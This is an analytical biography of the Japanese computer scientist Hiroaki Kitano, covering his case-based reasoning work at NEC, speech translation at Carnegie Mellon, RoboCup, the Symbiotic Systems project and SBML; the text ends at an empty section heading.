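# Hiroaki Kitano's career, from Kyoto University and NEC to chief technology officer of Sony Group

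## Education, work at NEC and an outline of the career

Hiroaki Kitano (born 1961) is a Japanese computer scientist. He heads Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL) and is Chief Technology Fellow of Sony Group, where he was chief technology officer (CTO) for three years. He has worked on machine translation, company-wide knowledge systems, robots and cell biology. Few researchers who move into management change fields so often, and Kitano tended to start in a new field while he still held a job in the previous one. He earned his doctorate by a route that requires no enrolment.

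### Posts and dates

The fullest list of Kitano's posts up to 2012 is in *北野 宏明* (his name in Japanese), a Japanese CV from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where he is an adjunct professor. *Hiroaki Kitano*, a profile from his employer, Sony CSL, gives the most exact dates for the years since.

| Dates | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Bachelor's degree in physics, International Christian University, Tokyo |
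| 1984–1993 | NEC, software production technology laboratory |
| 1988–1994 | Visiting researcher in machine translation, Carnegie Mellon University |
| September 1991 | Doctorate in engineering, Kyoto University |
| August 1993 | Researcher at Sony CSL; senior researcher from July 1996 |
| April 1996–June 1998 | Executive adviser to Sony's D21 laboratory |
| October 1998–September 2003 | Director of a project under ERATO, a government programme that funds research built around one named director |
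| April 2001 onwards | Head of the Systems Biology Institute |
| June 2002–June 2011 | Board member and deputy director of Sony CSL |
| October 2003–September 2008 | Principal investigator, ERATO-SORST Kitano project |
| June 2009–October 2011 | Principal investigator at the body that prepared the founding of OIST |
| July 2011 onwards | President and chief executive of Sony CSL |
| November 2011 onwards | Adjunct professor at OIST |
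| April 2022–March 2025 | CTO of Sony Group |
| 2025 onwards | Chief Technology Fellow of Sony Group |

He also held visiting posts at Keio University, the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Genetics, among others. He is the founding president of the RoboCup Federation, which runs robot football tournaments. In 2021 he set up the Nobel Turing Challenge, a proposal to build by 2050 an AI that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

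Biographies of Kitano differ on when he stopped being CTO. According to Sony CSL, he held the post as Senior Executive Vice President until March 2024, then as Executive Deputy President until March 2025. CIFAR's *Hiroaki Kitano*, a page from a Canadian research organisation that he advises, still lists him as CTO with the earlier rank, so the text probably predates the March 2024 change. The Milken Institute's *Hiroaki Kitano*, a speaker's biography from an American think tank, gives the term as 2022 to 2024 and the start of the fellowship as 2025. Its 2024 end date may refer to Sony's financial year, which ended in March 2025. Sony CSL's dates are preferable, and they also fit SIGGRAPH Asia's *Hiroaki Kitano*, a conference biography that lists him as CTO with the later rank.

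Agreement between such pages is weak evidence, because most of them rest on text from Kitano or his employers. The Milken Institute says that speakers provide their own biographies and that it does not verify them. The wording of the World Economic Forum's *Hiroaki Kitano* is almost identical to that of Sony CSL's profile. The shared sourcing hardly matters for dates of employment, since Sony knows whom it employed, but it matters more for research credit. According to Sony CSL's page, Kitano "helped pioneer and define" systems biology, the study of how the parts of a cell or organism work together as a system, whereas the Milken version has him as having "pioneered" it.

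### NEC, Carnegie Mellon and the Kyoto doctorate

Kitano joined NEC, the Japanese electronics and computer company, in 1984, straight after his physics degree. According to Nature Café, a report on a panel discussion for science students, he began research in earnest four years later, when he went to Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. NEC seems to have kept him on its staff throughout, since OIST lists him there until 1993, which overlaps with five of his years as a visiting researcher. His publications from the period show both affiliations. *Toward High Performance Machine Translation* (Kitano, Moldovan and Cha, 1991) lists his address as Carnegie Mellon. *Retrieving Cases from Relational Data-Bases* (Shimazu, Kitano and Shibata, 1993) gives an NEC e-mail address for him in the year he moved to Sony.

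During this period, on 24 September 1991, Kyoto University awarded him a doctorate in engineering for a thesis on speech translation, *Massively parallel model of speech-to-speech dialogue translation*. Japan's National Diet Library catalogues the degree as *otsu* number 7633. Japanese universities award *otsu* doctorates to people who submit a thesis without having completed the doctoral course, often after years of research in a company, while those who complete the course receive a *kō* doctorate. He could therefore earn the degree from Pittsburgh.

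Kyushu University's *学位論文申請の手引き* (2025), a guide for thesis applicants in its design school, gives one set of requirements for this route. Candidates need at least seven years of research experience after a first degree, or four after a master's, and as a rule three peer-reviewed papers. They must pass a preliminary examination before the examination of the thesis itself, and the university must confirm that their scholarship matches that of graduates of the doctoral course. Kyoto's rules in 1991 may well have differed. Kitano would only just have qualified under Kyushu's rules, seven years after his physics degree, and only if the university had counted his time at NEC as research.

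The library's catalogue entry lists no supervisor. An outside candidate does not need one in the usual sense, so it is unclear which professor at Kyoto took up the thesis.

### SQUAD, an adviser built from other people's experience

Kitano's main project for NEC itself was SQUAD, the Software Quality Control Advisor. It used case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by finding similar past cases and adapting their solutions.

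The usual alternative at the time was an expert system that ran on general rules, which engineers had to draw out of specialists. In *CBR in Context*, the introduction to a collection of papers on case-based reasoning, Leake (1996) explains that this went badly because specialists struggle to state their rules, and nobody can be sure that the rules they do state are enough. But specialists are often happy to tell stories about past jobs. Case-based reasoning uses these stories directly, on the assumptions that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problem people meet tend to recur.

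A full case-based system identifies which features of a new problem matter and retrieves stored cases with similar features. It then adapts the solution of the closest case, tries the result and stores what happened, including failures. Suppose that a software team keeps shipping faults because specification changes never reach the testers. A rule-based adviser can help only if somebody foresaw this problem and wrote a rule for it, whereas a case-based adviser can help if another team had similar trouble and recorded what it did.

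The NEC group was most interested in the need for people to write cases down. In *Building Large-Scale and Corporate-Wide Case-Based Systems*, Kitano, Shibata and colleagues (1992) set up a "corporate-wide case acquisition algorithm" whose steps people carry out. They argued that a company-wide system works only if its designers treat the organisation's routines as part of the algorithm. Staff submit written accounts of their experience, the computer makes these available to everyone else, and colleagues who apply them gain experience to write up in turn. However good the software is, the system keeps learning only if people keep submitting cases.

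NEC was a favourable place to try this because many of its engineers were already used to discussing quality in an organised way through SWQC, a company-wide software quality programme that combined direction from the top with twelve kinds of grass-roots activity. But before a computer can search written reports as cases, somebody must decide what information every case has to contain, fix a format for it and extract it from the free text. Leake calls this work "case engineering" and notes that it can take considerable effort at the start. Adding cases afterwards is much easier.

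SQUAD's library came to hold more than 25,000 cases, which was large for its day but not the largest. Leake cites a research system tested with 1,000 cases, a diagnostic aid for jet engines with 16,000 and a forecasting system for power plants with 87,000.

To search a library like this, case-based systems commonly use nearest-neighbour matching. The program compares the new problem T with a stored case S on each of n attributes, such as the programming language or the stage of development, and adds up the results:

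similarity(T, S) = w₁·f₁(T₁, S₁) + w₂·f₂(T₂, S₂) + … + wₙ·fₙ(Tₙ, Sₙ)

Each function f scores how alike the two values of one attribute are, and each weight w sets how much that attribute counts. The program computes this sum for every stored case and ranks the cases by total.

None of this is sophisticated, and Kitano and colleagues stressed that they used "very simple algorithms" and that success depended on fitting together the work of machines and people. That conclusion is believable, but SQUAD also left the hardest step to its users, who had to adapt the old cases it proposed. Leake explains that many systems of the time did the same because a program that adapts solutions needs rules about the subject, and people often choose case-based reasoning because they lack such rules. Simple algorithms were therefore enough to find relevant experience, while the engineers did the rest of the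 reasoning.

The evidence also comes from a single company, and from the people who built the system. It is good evidence that the scheme was workable, since a library of 25,000 cases could hardly exist unless a great many employees had contributed to it. But the library's size doesn't show whether SQUAD improved NEC's software. That would require comparing faults or costs in groups that used it with those in similar groups that did not. Leake's description is not an independent check, because it draws on a chapter that Kitano and his NEC colleague Hideo Shimazu wrote for the same book.

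### CASE-METHOD and the missing baseline

The group next turned its experience into a procedure for others. *Case-Method* (Kitano, Shimazu and Shibata, 1993) sets out what managers, engineers and subject experts should each do when they build a large case-based system, and provides software tools to support the work. The procedure was worth publishing because most research on case-based reasoning concerned what happens inside the program. Three years later, Leake still thought that industry would not fully accept the technique until it had development methods of this kind.

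The main result in the abstract, a "significant workload reduction in system development and maintenance (more than 1/12)", is ambiguous. Read literally, it is a saving of a little over 8%. It could also mean that the work shrank to less than a twelfth of what it had been, a saving of over 91%. The second reading fits the word "significant" better, and the slip is easy to make in a second language, but the abstract gives neither a starting figure nor a number of hours to confirm it. Without such a figure, the fraction is not a reliable measure of success.

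Even the larger figure would cover only the cost of building and maintaining such systems, not how useful their advice was. The abstract also mentions a "qualitative change in corporate activities", which may have been the more important effect for a project about getting people to share experience, but the phrase is too vague to assess. Leake names Compaq's help-desk system as a case where the benefit was easier to see. The company built it in six months, and it paid for itself within a year.

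### Similarity search in an ordinary database

The third piece of work dealt with the difficulty of finding similar cases in relational databases, where companies keep their important information. These databases store records in tables, which users search with a standard language, SQL. An ordinary SQL query returns only the records that match its conditions exactly, but someone looking for relevant experience wants the nearest matches, including cases that differ on a point or two.

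Shimazu and colleagues found a way to get nearest-neighbour results from such a database without changing it. Their program, CARET, calculates similarity for the possible forms of the query instead of scoring each stored case. In an example with invented numbers, an engineer asks for cases about testing software written in C. Language has a weight of 0.6 and stage of development 0.4. C++ counts as 0.8 similar to C, and integration as 0.5 similar to testing.

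| Form of the query | Similarity to the original request |
|---|---|
| C, testing | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.00 |
| C++, testing | 0.48 + 0.4 = 0.88 |
| C, integration | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.80 |
| C++, integration | 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68 |

Every case that matches a given form has the same score, so the program can send the queries to the database in order, highest score first, and stop when it has enough results. Here it calculates four scores, whether the library holds a hundred cases or 25,000. But each added attribute multiplies the number of forms. Ten attributes with three acceptable values each would give 59,049 forms, more than the number of cases in SQUAD, so a practical system has to limit the variations it tries.

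Shimazu and colleagues tested the method on NEC's software quality system. It gave results equivalent to those of a version without a relational database, and it responded fast enough for use. This is the easiest of the group's results to trust, even though the developers ran the test themselves, because the claim is narrow and technical, and anyone with both programs could check it. Kitano's share in this result is also the least certain. He is first author of the papers on SQUAD and CASE-METHOD, but Shimazu is first author here and continued to develop CARET after Kitano had left NEC. In 1994 Shimazu et al. adapted it for staff who answer customers' questions, as described in *Case-Based Retrieval Interface Adapted to Customer-Initiated Dialogues in Help Desk Operations*.

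Kitano and other researchers were tackling the same search problem with special hardware, spreading a large case library over many processors. While his NEC colleagues fitted similarity search into a standard database, he was in Pittsburgh working on translation from stored examples with massively parallel computers, in which hundreds or thousands of processors run at once. The Pittsburgh work won him the Computers and Thought Award in 1993.

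## Speech translation at Carnegie Mellon and the 1993 Computers and Thought Award

Kitano's main project in Pittsburgh was ΦDmDialog, a system that translated spoken Japanese into spoken English. Carnegie Mellon's Center for Machine Translation demonstrated it publicly from March 1989. It handled only conversations about registering for a conference, and drew on sample dialogues from ATR, a Japanese research institute developing telephones that interpret. Kitano (1990) described the system in *ΦDmDialog* as one of the first to translate speech to speech, and the first to show that a machine might interpret while the speaker is still talking.

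Kitano had trained as a simultaneous interpreter, and wrote that the work would not have started without the intuitions this gave him. In *A massively parallel model of speech-to-speech dialog translation* (1989), Kitano, Tomabechi and colleagues gave the project's scientific aim as modelling how interpreters think. The system was designed for a massively parallel computer, but the early version only simulated one. It ran on an IBM workstation with a Matsushita speech recogniser and a DECtalk voice synthesiser attached, according to Kitano's 1990 conference paper *Incremental Sentence Production with a Parallel Marker-Passing Algorithm*.

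### Translation from examples

Most translation programs of the 1980s used grammar rules written by linguists to work out a sentence's structure and meaning, then expressed that meaning in the other language. In their 1991 paper on translation hardware, Kitano and colleagues complained that such programs took from a few seconds to a few minutes per sentence. The programs also became unmanageable as they grew, because it was hard to trace how a new rule would work in combination with the existing ones.

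Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University had proposed in 1984 that a machine could instead translate by analogy with sentences whose translations it already had. If it has stored "I want to attend the conference" with a Japanese version, it can translate "I want to attend the workshop" by changing one noun. This approach, called memory-based translation, retrieves stored examples that resemble the input and relies little on hand-written rules. It is close to the case-based reasoning that Kitano's NEC group used for software advice, and Somers (2001) later described translation by example as case-based reasoning.

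ΦDmDialog was a hybrid of the two approaches. Its memory was a network of concepts and stored sequences, some of them specific phrases and others as general as grammar rules. Kitano preferred specific phrases where the system had them, because rules alone can produce grammatical sentences that no native speaker would say. But someone still had to write the general sequences, and for the version that ran on special hardware, Kitano and colleagues compiled the whole network from grammar rules. The system therefore depended more on hand-written rules than the label "memory-based" suggests.

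### How marker passing works

The system found the stored sequences that fit a sentence by marker passing, a method that sends small tokens called markers along the links of the network. Many markers can move at once, so the method suits a parallel machine.

Kitano and colleagues demonstrated it on the sentence "John wanted to attend IJCAI-91", where IJCAI-91 is an AI conference. (The hardware version translated from English into Japanese.) In a slightly simplified version, the network would hold one sequence for wanting, "[person] wanted to [event]", and another for attending, "attend [conference]".

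1. At the start, a prediction marker sits on the first element of each sequence. In the wanting sequence this is the slot for a person.
2. The word "John" activates the node for John. An activation marker climbs from there to more general concepts, "male person" and then "person".
3. The activation marker meets the prediction marker at the person slot. The system records that John is the one who wants something, and the prediction marker moves to "wanted".
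4. "Wanted" and "to" match in turn, which brings the prediction to the event slot. From there it passes down to sequences that could fill the slot, including the one for attending.
5. "Attend" and "IJCAI-91" complete the attending sequence. An activation marker climbs from it to the event slot and completes the wanting sequence as well.

Many sentences activate more than one complete reading, so the system gives each one a penalty score and keeps the one with the lowest score. In another example, "Juntae solved a problem with the simulator", either Juntae used the simulator to solve the problem or the simulator had the problem. An earlier sentence had mentioned bugs in the simulator, so the second reading received no extra penalty. The first received a penalty of 15 because nothing in memory connected Juntae with the simulator in the way it required. Choosing the second reading is sensible,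 although a different earlier sentence could have reversed the choice.

The same principle also applied to speech sounds. In *Massively Parallel Parsing in ΦDmDialog*, Kitano, Mitamura and Tomita (1989) used markers that carried probabilities based partly on how often the recogniser confused one sound with another. The system could then use expectations about the dialogue to help identify what had been said.

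### Interpreting before the speaker has finished

Kitano studied recordings of telephone dialogues and found that a single Japanese sentence could easily last 15 seconds. If a system starts translating only when the sentence is over, and the reply also takes 15 seconds, the first speaker waits at least 30 seconds before hearing any of the reply. He thought nobody would put up with this delay.

ΦDmDialog built its output while analysing the input. When it recognised a concept, it placed a generation marker on the matching word or phrase in the target language, and this marker moved up to its slot in a target-language sequence. A verbalisation marker moved along that sequence from left to right and collected the words as the slots filled. If a later slot filled early, its word stayed there until the verbalisation marker arrived.

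Kitano's English-to-Japanese example is "I want to attend the conference because I am interested in interpreting telephony". The system can translate the first clause as *kaigi ni sanka shitai* before the speaker gives the reason. It translates clause by clause because English and Japanese word order differ too much for it to use smaller units.

Japanese input is harder because the verb comes at the end of the clause and any "not" comes after the verb. A system that starts too early may say that somebody will attend when the speaker is about to say they won't. Kitano's solution was to wait until the next clause began, which works because most Japanese utterances have several clauses. He acknowledged that there was no established theory of when to commit to an interpretation. *The making of a speech-to-speech translation system* (Kitano, 1990) lists simultaneous translation among the project's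 major difficulties, along with combining linguistic and statistical methods and using the dialogue to improve speech recognition.

### SNAP and IXM2

The design ran on two parallel research machines. One was the Semantic Network Array Processor (SNAP), which Dan Moldovan's group at the University of Southern California designed for marker passing. It had 160 processors that each stored 1,024 nodes of the network, for a total of 163,840. Kitano's version of the translator for SNAP was called DMSNAP.

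Kitano had to simplify the markers to make the design fit the hardware. In the original design, a marker could carry a whole grammatical description of a phrase, with no limit on its size, so every processor would have needed enough memory and power to compare such descriptions. DMSNAP's markers carried only bits, numbers and the addresses of other nodes, and a separate network checked the grammar instead. DMSNAP also seems to have lost simultaneous output, because in the worked example it starts producing the Japanese only after it has analysed the whole English sentence.

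Kitano and Moldovan's 1992 paper *Semantic Network Array Processor as a Massively Parallel Computing Platform* reported parsing times for five sentences of four to ten words. The times ranged from 0.55 to 1.65 milliseconds at a clock speed of 10 MHz. The seven-word sentence about Juntae and the simulator took the longest, more than one of ten words, presumably because it was ambiguous. The 1991 timings came from a precise simulation because the team was still assembling the machine, and the 1992 timings may well have too.

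The results from IXM2, a machine from Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory, are firmer. IXM2 used associative memory, which compares a pattern with many stored entries at once. *The IXM2 parallel associative processor for AI* (Higuchi, Handa and colleagues, 1994) describes a machine with 73 transputers, processors made for linking together. *Massively Parallel Memory-Based Parsing* (Kitano and Higuchi, 1991) reports tests of a parser on actual parallel hardware with real data. The parser took a few milliseconds per sentence, and its running time grew no faster than sentence length.

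These are large gains over programs that took seconds or minutes, but the figures cover only parsing, and a conversation has other delays. An interpreter that must wait several seconds for a Japanese verb gains little by parsing the clause in one millisecond instead of a hundred. The speed was more useful for searching the many possible interpretations of a stretch of sound and for processing text in bulk. Kitano and colleagues had both uses in mind, and calculated that such a machine could parse more than three million sentences an hour.

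### How well did it translate?

DMSNAP covered what Kitano and colleagues called a "substantial portion" of ATR's conference-registration material, a small domain of 329 sentences and a 450-word vocabulary. More importantly, its builders may have prepared the network for those sentences, so the coverage is little evidence of how the system would handle new ones.

In his review of *Speech-to-speech translation* (Kitano, 1994), the book version of the thesis, Nigel Ward of the University of Tokyo objected mainly that he found no evidence that the system could handle new input (Ward, 1995). He pointed out that it is easy to see how a parallel machine can translate quickly if each processor holds one sentence with its translation. Apart from timings, the only specific statement on performance he could find was that one version covered more than 300 sentences.

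One of Kitano's answers was that no sentence is infinitely long, so a large enough memory could hold them all. That would be difficult in practice, because a vocabulary of 450 words allows about 3.4 × 10²⁶ strings of ten words. If only one in a billion billion made sense, there would still be 340 million to store.

His better answer was the network itself, with its general slots. Ward thought the book failed to explain how this would work for new sentences. The articles are somewhat clearer. Any known person can fill John's slot, and by 1992 the sample sentence had John attending a different conference, Coling-92, so the mechanism did allow new combinations of familiar parts. The evidence doesn't include a test in which somebody judged translations of sentences that the builders had set aside beforehand, so the system's speed is well supported but its quality is unknown.

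Ward also questioned how original the work was. Kitano had written that nobody had studied memory-based processing in machine translation, but his Carnegie Mellon colleague Hideto Tomabechi had done so in 1987. Ward thought the book drew "very heavily" on a 1989 report by Tomabechi and others. Kitano had co-written that report, so he was drawing partly on joint work. In his 1990 article he thanked Tomabechi, and credited Higuchi and Moldovan's group with the implementations on their machines. His main contribution was probably combining these parts into one system and attempting simultaneous interpretation.

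### The award and the lecture

The Computers and Thought Award goes to outstanding young scientists in AI. IJCAI presents it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and originally funded it with royalties from the book *Computers and Thought*. Kitano won the award in 1993. Earlier winners include Terry Winograd, David Marr and Rodney Brooks.

According to the cover of his book, Kitano won the award for the translation work. Ward found it "not hard to guess" why the work had appealed to the committee, because the system combined many of the field's main ideas, including parallel search, memory-based reasoning and the recognition of a speaker's plans, and Kitano wrote about it with great excitement. Those are reasonable grounds for a prize for young researchers, but they leave open Ward's question of whether the system worked.

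Kitano's award lecture, *Computers and Thought Award: Challenges of Massive Parallelism* (1993), which fills 22 pages of the conference proceedings, was about massively parallel AI, a field he regarded as having grown out of the translation project. AbeBooks' description of the 1994 book he co-edited on the subject gives two arguments for the field. Parallel machines let researchers use far more data in real time, which makes methods such as memory-based reasoning practical. They also offer a way to imitate natural processes that are themselves massively parallel. According to OIST's *Professor Hiroaki Kitano recognized as AAAI Fellow*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence mentioned this work when it made him a fellow in 2021.

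### Computing, data and modelling

Kitano set out the first of those arguments in a short 1993 paper, *Massively Parallel Artificial Intelligence and Grand Challenge AI Applications*. He began by describing how researchers often built a clever program for a tiny domain, hoping that more money would scale it up, and then found that it could not grow. He proposed starting with simple systems that were useful in the real world and making them more intelligent over time. He argued that success would depend on massive computing, massive data and appropriate modelling.

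For computing he cited chess, where the strength of programs had risen almost in line with the power of their hardware. For modelling he used SPHINX, a speech recogniser whose accuracy improved as its models of speech became more sophisticated. His case for data rested mainly on comparisons between stored examples and older methods:

| Task | Stored examples | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning occupation codes to census returns | 57% | 37% (expert system) |
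| Assigning industry codes to census returns | 83% | 57% (expert system) |
| Translating Japanese phrases of the form "A *no* B" | 89% | about 40–50% (traditional translation systems) |

"A *no* B" is difficult to translate because the particle *no* can express almost any relation between two nouns. *Kyōto no kaigi* is a conference in Kyoto, while *kaigi no mokuteki* is the purpose of a conference. Writing rules for every relation is hard, and it is much easier to look up how translators handled similar nouns.

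The margins are large enough to take seriously, but they come from tasks with short answers, where a program mostly has to choose among known options. Translating a whole conversation is much harder. The comparisons also change both the method and the data, and isolating the effect of data would require testing the same system with libraries of different sizes. Kitano included a graph of accuracy improving as the library grows, but he presented it as a general relationship and gave no such figures for these three tasks. None of the percentages comes from ΦDmDialog. ATR built the system that translated the *no* phrases, and other researchers built the census coder.

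### The grand challenges since 1993

Kitano wanted researchers to prove the approach on "grand challenges", applications with great social, economic or scientific impact. He published a partial list of these from two 1992 workshops, one in the United States and one that he organised in Tokyo. He and five co-authors returned to the theme at the 1993 IJCAI conference in *Grand Challenge AI Applications* (Kitano, von Hahn and colleagues, 1993). He later launched RoboCup and the Nobel Turing Challenge in the same spirit.

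| Challenge on the 1993 list | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Speech-to-speech translation | Ordinary consumer products do it. Apple added live translation to its AirPods earphones in 2025. |
| Human genome analysis | An international project finished the main sequence in 2003, and researchers filled almost all the remaining gaps by 2022. |
| Master-level shogi (Japanese chess) and Go | Programs beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the reigning shogi Meijin, or grand master, in 2017. |
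| Robots and programs for daily tasks | Robot vacuum cleaners are common. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid, with remote operators to help it. |
| Intelligent vehicles | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, within set areas. |
| A universal information service | Chatbots with web search find, summarise and translate material from many sources. |

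Household robots are probably the furthest behind, and the rest of the list has held up very well. The information service was Kitano's own idea, a system that could search newspapers, databases, images and television, then summarise, translate or analyse trends in what it found. People now use chatbots in a similar way.

He was also right about scale. The systems that met these challenges used vastly more computing and data than was available in 1993. Long before governments began to compete over AI chips, he proposed an index of "Gross National Computing Power" to measure a country's industrial strength. His third factor, modelling, is harder to test, because if a project with plenty of data and computing fails, people can always blame its modelling. The claim becomes useful only when somebody specifies which kind of model to build.

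He was less accurate about who would do the work. He expected international projects because he thought no single institution or country could afford systems on a real-world scale. The genome project fits this prediction, but individual companies developed the leading Go program and many of the driverless cars. Speech translation advanced for some years in public-facing research institutes. Yokoo's *Integration of Translation Systems for Spontaneous Speech* describes a later ATR system that translated in both directions, almost in real time, with a vocabulary of 13,000 words, nearly thirty times that of DMSNAP. It ran on a PC rather than a special parallel machine.

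The successful systems differ most from Kitano's in how they use examples. A memory-based system like his stores its examples and searches them for each new input, using a similarity measure designed largely by people. That search is why Kitano needed so much parallel hardware during translation. A neural network uses examples in training to adjust a very large number of numerical weights. It can then translate without looking the examples up, and it has learned from them which similarities matter. This gives it a much better chance with a sentence that matches nothing in the training data, the case Ward had asked about.

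Go provides a direct test of Kitano's argument that human masters memorise records of past matches and probably reason from them, so a machine that combined such a memory with search and learning should reach their level. The AlphaGo program that beat Lee did learn partly from human games, though it stored what it learned in neural networks. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat the earlier version 100–0. Kitano was right that search and learning were essential, but the program did not need records of past human matches.

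AI systems still use retrieval. Chatbots look up documents to answer questions about recent events, and AlphaFold, the neural network that predicts protein structures, searches databases for related proteins before making a prediction. In both, a trained network interprets what the search finds. ΦDmDialog also had a small neural network, which helped choose among possible wordings, but Kitano provided simpler context markers to replace it when it needed too much computing.

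## Robots and systems biology at Sony CSL, ERATO and OIST

Kitano began turning towards biology while he was still building ΦDmDialog. In 1990 he published a method for designing neural networks by imitating how organisms grow from genes. After he joined Sony CSL in 1993, growth and evolution became his main subject.

### Growing a neural network from rules

A genetic algorithm can search for a good way to connect the neurons in a neural network. It tests a population of random designs, then combines and alters the best ones to make the next generation. Direct encoding, the simplest way to write down a design, uses one bit for every possible connection, so ten neurons need 100 bits and a thousand need a million. In *Designing Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms with Graph Generation System* (1990), Kitano blamed direct encoding for earlier researchers' poor results with larger networks.

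His algorithm searched for rules that grow the wiring. Each rule replaces a symbol with a two-by-two block, and the process repeats until only ones and zeros remain. A small example:

```
S → A B     A → 0 1     B → 1 1     C → 0 0
    C A         0 0         1 1         0 0

S grows into   0 1 1 1
               0 0 1 1
               0 0 0 1
               0 0 0 0
```

The 1 in the first row and third column means that neuron 1 sends signals to neuron 3. In this network, every neuron sends signals to all the later ones. Symbol A appears twice, so a single description produces the same wiring in two places. Another round of replacement would double the number of neurons, possibly with few extra rules. The scheme is also closer to biology, because human DNA is far too short to list each of the brain's connections.

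A seminar summary by Shemer (1998), in *Artificial life Seminar 1998*, describes the tests. The networks had to pass a pattern of four or eight signals through a middle layer and reproduce it as output. Each network had ten rounds of training, and those with smaller errors scored higher. The search for rules found good networks faster than direct encoding did, and its results depended less on network size.

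Siddiqi and Lucas (1998) challenged this result in *A comparison of matrix rewriting versus direct encoding for evolving neural networks*, where direct encoding found good networks just as efficiently. Kitano's test networks were also very small. One with eight inputs, three middle neurons and eight outputs needs only 361 bits in direct encoding, so it is weak evidence about large networks. The general idea of reusing information has held up better than the claimed speed-up. According to Helms and Clune, in *Improving HybrID*, encodings that reuse information do better on regular problems but have difficulty with irregularities, which most real problems contain.

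Kitano's mid-1990s page at Sony CSL gives his theme as the "emergence and evolution of intelligence". Translation had become only an expected by-product, in the form of real-time translation of television captions. His papers from 1994 and 1995 model how cells become different from one another, how nervous systems form, and how hormones affect learning.

### RoboCup

Robot football came out of the workshop on grand challenges that Kitano organised in Tokyo in 1992. The following year he, Minoru Asada of Osaka University and Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the Electrotechnical Laboratory proposed a "Robot J-League", named after Japan's new professional football league. Researchers abroad asked to join, and the founders renamed it the Robot World Cup, or RoboCup. Its goal is for a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human world champions under official rules by 2050.

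Unlike chess, in which players take turns and see the whole board, football requires players to act in real time on partial and unreliable information, and to make their own decisions while working with teammates. The first RoboCup took place in Nagoya in August 1997, three months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. About 40 teams entered, using simulated players or small wheeled robots.

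Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia independently proposed robot football in 1992, before Kitano did, and his group built small radio-controlled cars that played it. RoboCup depended on other people's technical work, especially Itsuki Noda's simulator, and on organisers such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon. Kitano chaired its international committee. He deserves most credit for helping to turn the idea into a yearly competition with common rules, which lets researchers compare their methods directly.

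The robots have improved a lot but are still far from the goal. In June 2025 four university teams played three-a-side in Beijing with humanoids about the height of a small child. The robots found the ball, walked and shot without remote control, and Tsinghua University won the final 5–3. Several robots fell over, and staff carried some off on stretchers. A match against professionals would require robots that can sprint, jump and collide with people safely, so better software alone will not be enough.

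### AIBO

Toshitada Doi led the project to develop AIBO, the robot dog that Sony sold from 1999, and Masahiro Fujita was its leading engineer. Some biographies credit Kitano with developing AIBO, which overstates his role. Kitano advised Doi's D21 laboratory from 1996 to 1998, and he and Fujita wrote a 1998 paper on the four-legged prototype.

Kitano's clearest contribution was the connection with RoboCup. Teams played with prototypes of Sony's robot dogs in 1998, and a league for the dogs ran until 2008. Every team had the same hardware, so the matches compared their software. Kitano and Fujita were still writing together decades later. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists both on a ten-author paper from 2024 about lessons from small humanoids.

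### The Symbiotic Systems project

In October 1998 ERATO gave Kitano five years to try to found a new field. He called the project "Symbiotic Systems", meaning systems whose many different parts interact selectively to produce a function. One group of 15 researchers studied cells and embryos, and another of 11 built humanoid robots. Biology was originally the core of the plan. Robots were added partly because RoboCup was growing so fast, according to *ERATO「北野共生システムプロジェクト」追跡評価報告書*, a later evaluation by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which runs ERATO.

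The robotics group built three main robots:

| Robot | Purpose | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | Hearing | Microphones inside and outside a soundproof cover let it separate its own motor noise from other sounds. |
| PINO | Cheap walking humanoid | The group published all its mechanical drawings and circuit diagrams so that anyone could build one. |
| morph | Agile movement | The first two versions weighed 2 kg, had 26 movable axes and walked for 30 minutes on a battery. |

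PINO became the best known of the robots. It appeared at the Venice Biennale, at New York's Museum of Modern Art and in a music video by the singer Hikaru Utada. The designer Tatsuya Matsui worked on it from an early stage, which was unusual in robotics. Kitano also cared about design, and had won an award in 1996 for a boutique in Tokyo. The work on robot hearing probably had more scientific value. Hiroshi Okuno and Kazuhiro Nakadai continued it at Kyoto University and the Honda Research Institute, and it led to free software that helps robots tell apart people speaking at once.

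The biology group worked with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where 13 people took part. The theorists used a supercomputer in Tokyo, and most of the experiments took place at Caltech. The split caused problems, and JST's mid-term evaluators found the Tokyo laboratory poorly equipped for biology and the Caltech side too focused on computing.

Shuichi Onami's work on the nematode worm *C. elegans* best illustrates what the group wanted to do. His system photographed an embryo in slices half a micrometre apart and followed the nuclei as cells divided. According to JST's English summary, *KITANO Symbiotic Systems*, an analysis took several hours, whereas measuring by hand had taken an enormous amount of time. The system later helped to settle whether the cell pushes or pulls the nucleus from the sperm to the middle of a fertilised egg. Simulations showed that the two mechanisms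 would produce different patterns of movement, and measurements mostly matched pulling. The result appeared in 2005, two years after the ERATO project had ended. JST's *追跡評価用資料* (2009), the background document for the later evaluation, calls it the first concrete example of Kitano's approach.

### SBML, a shared format for models

The project's most widely used product was the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), a file format for models of biochemical reactions. Before SBML, each simulation program had its own format. Researchers who wanted to use someone else's model had to rewrite it, which took time and introduced errors.

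An SBML file lists the molecules that react, the products, the equation for the speed of each reaction, and the numbers in that equation with their units. If an enzyme turns substance A into substance B, for example, the file lists A and B, the starting amounts, and how the reaction's speed depends on the amount of A. Any program that reads SBML can run the same model.

A core group of six people from Kitano's project and Caltech worked out the first version with the agreement of 38 other researchers, and released it in March 2001. Kitano helped to start and organise the work, but Michael Hucka is first author of the main paper and Kitano is sixth. Herbert Sauro led the work on a companion system that let separate programs work together. Kitano's group also produced CellDesigner, a free program for drawing and simulating networks of reactions.

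The journal *Molecular Systems Biology* recommended the SBML format to its authors in 2005. In a 2007 survey of 125 researchers, a library for handling SBML files was the most popular specialist software, and CellDesigner came second. A common format makes it much easier for others to check models, though wide use of these tools doesn't show that the models were right.

### What systems biology was meant to do

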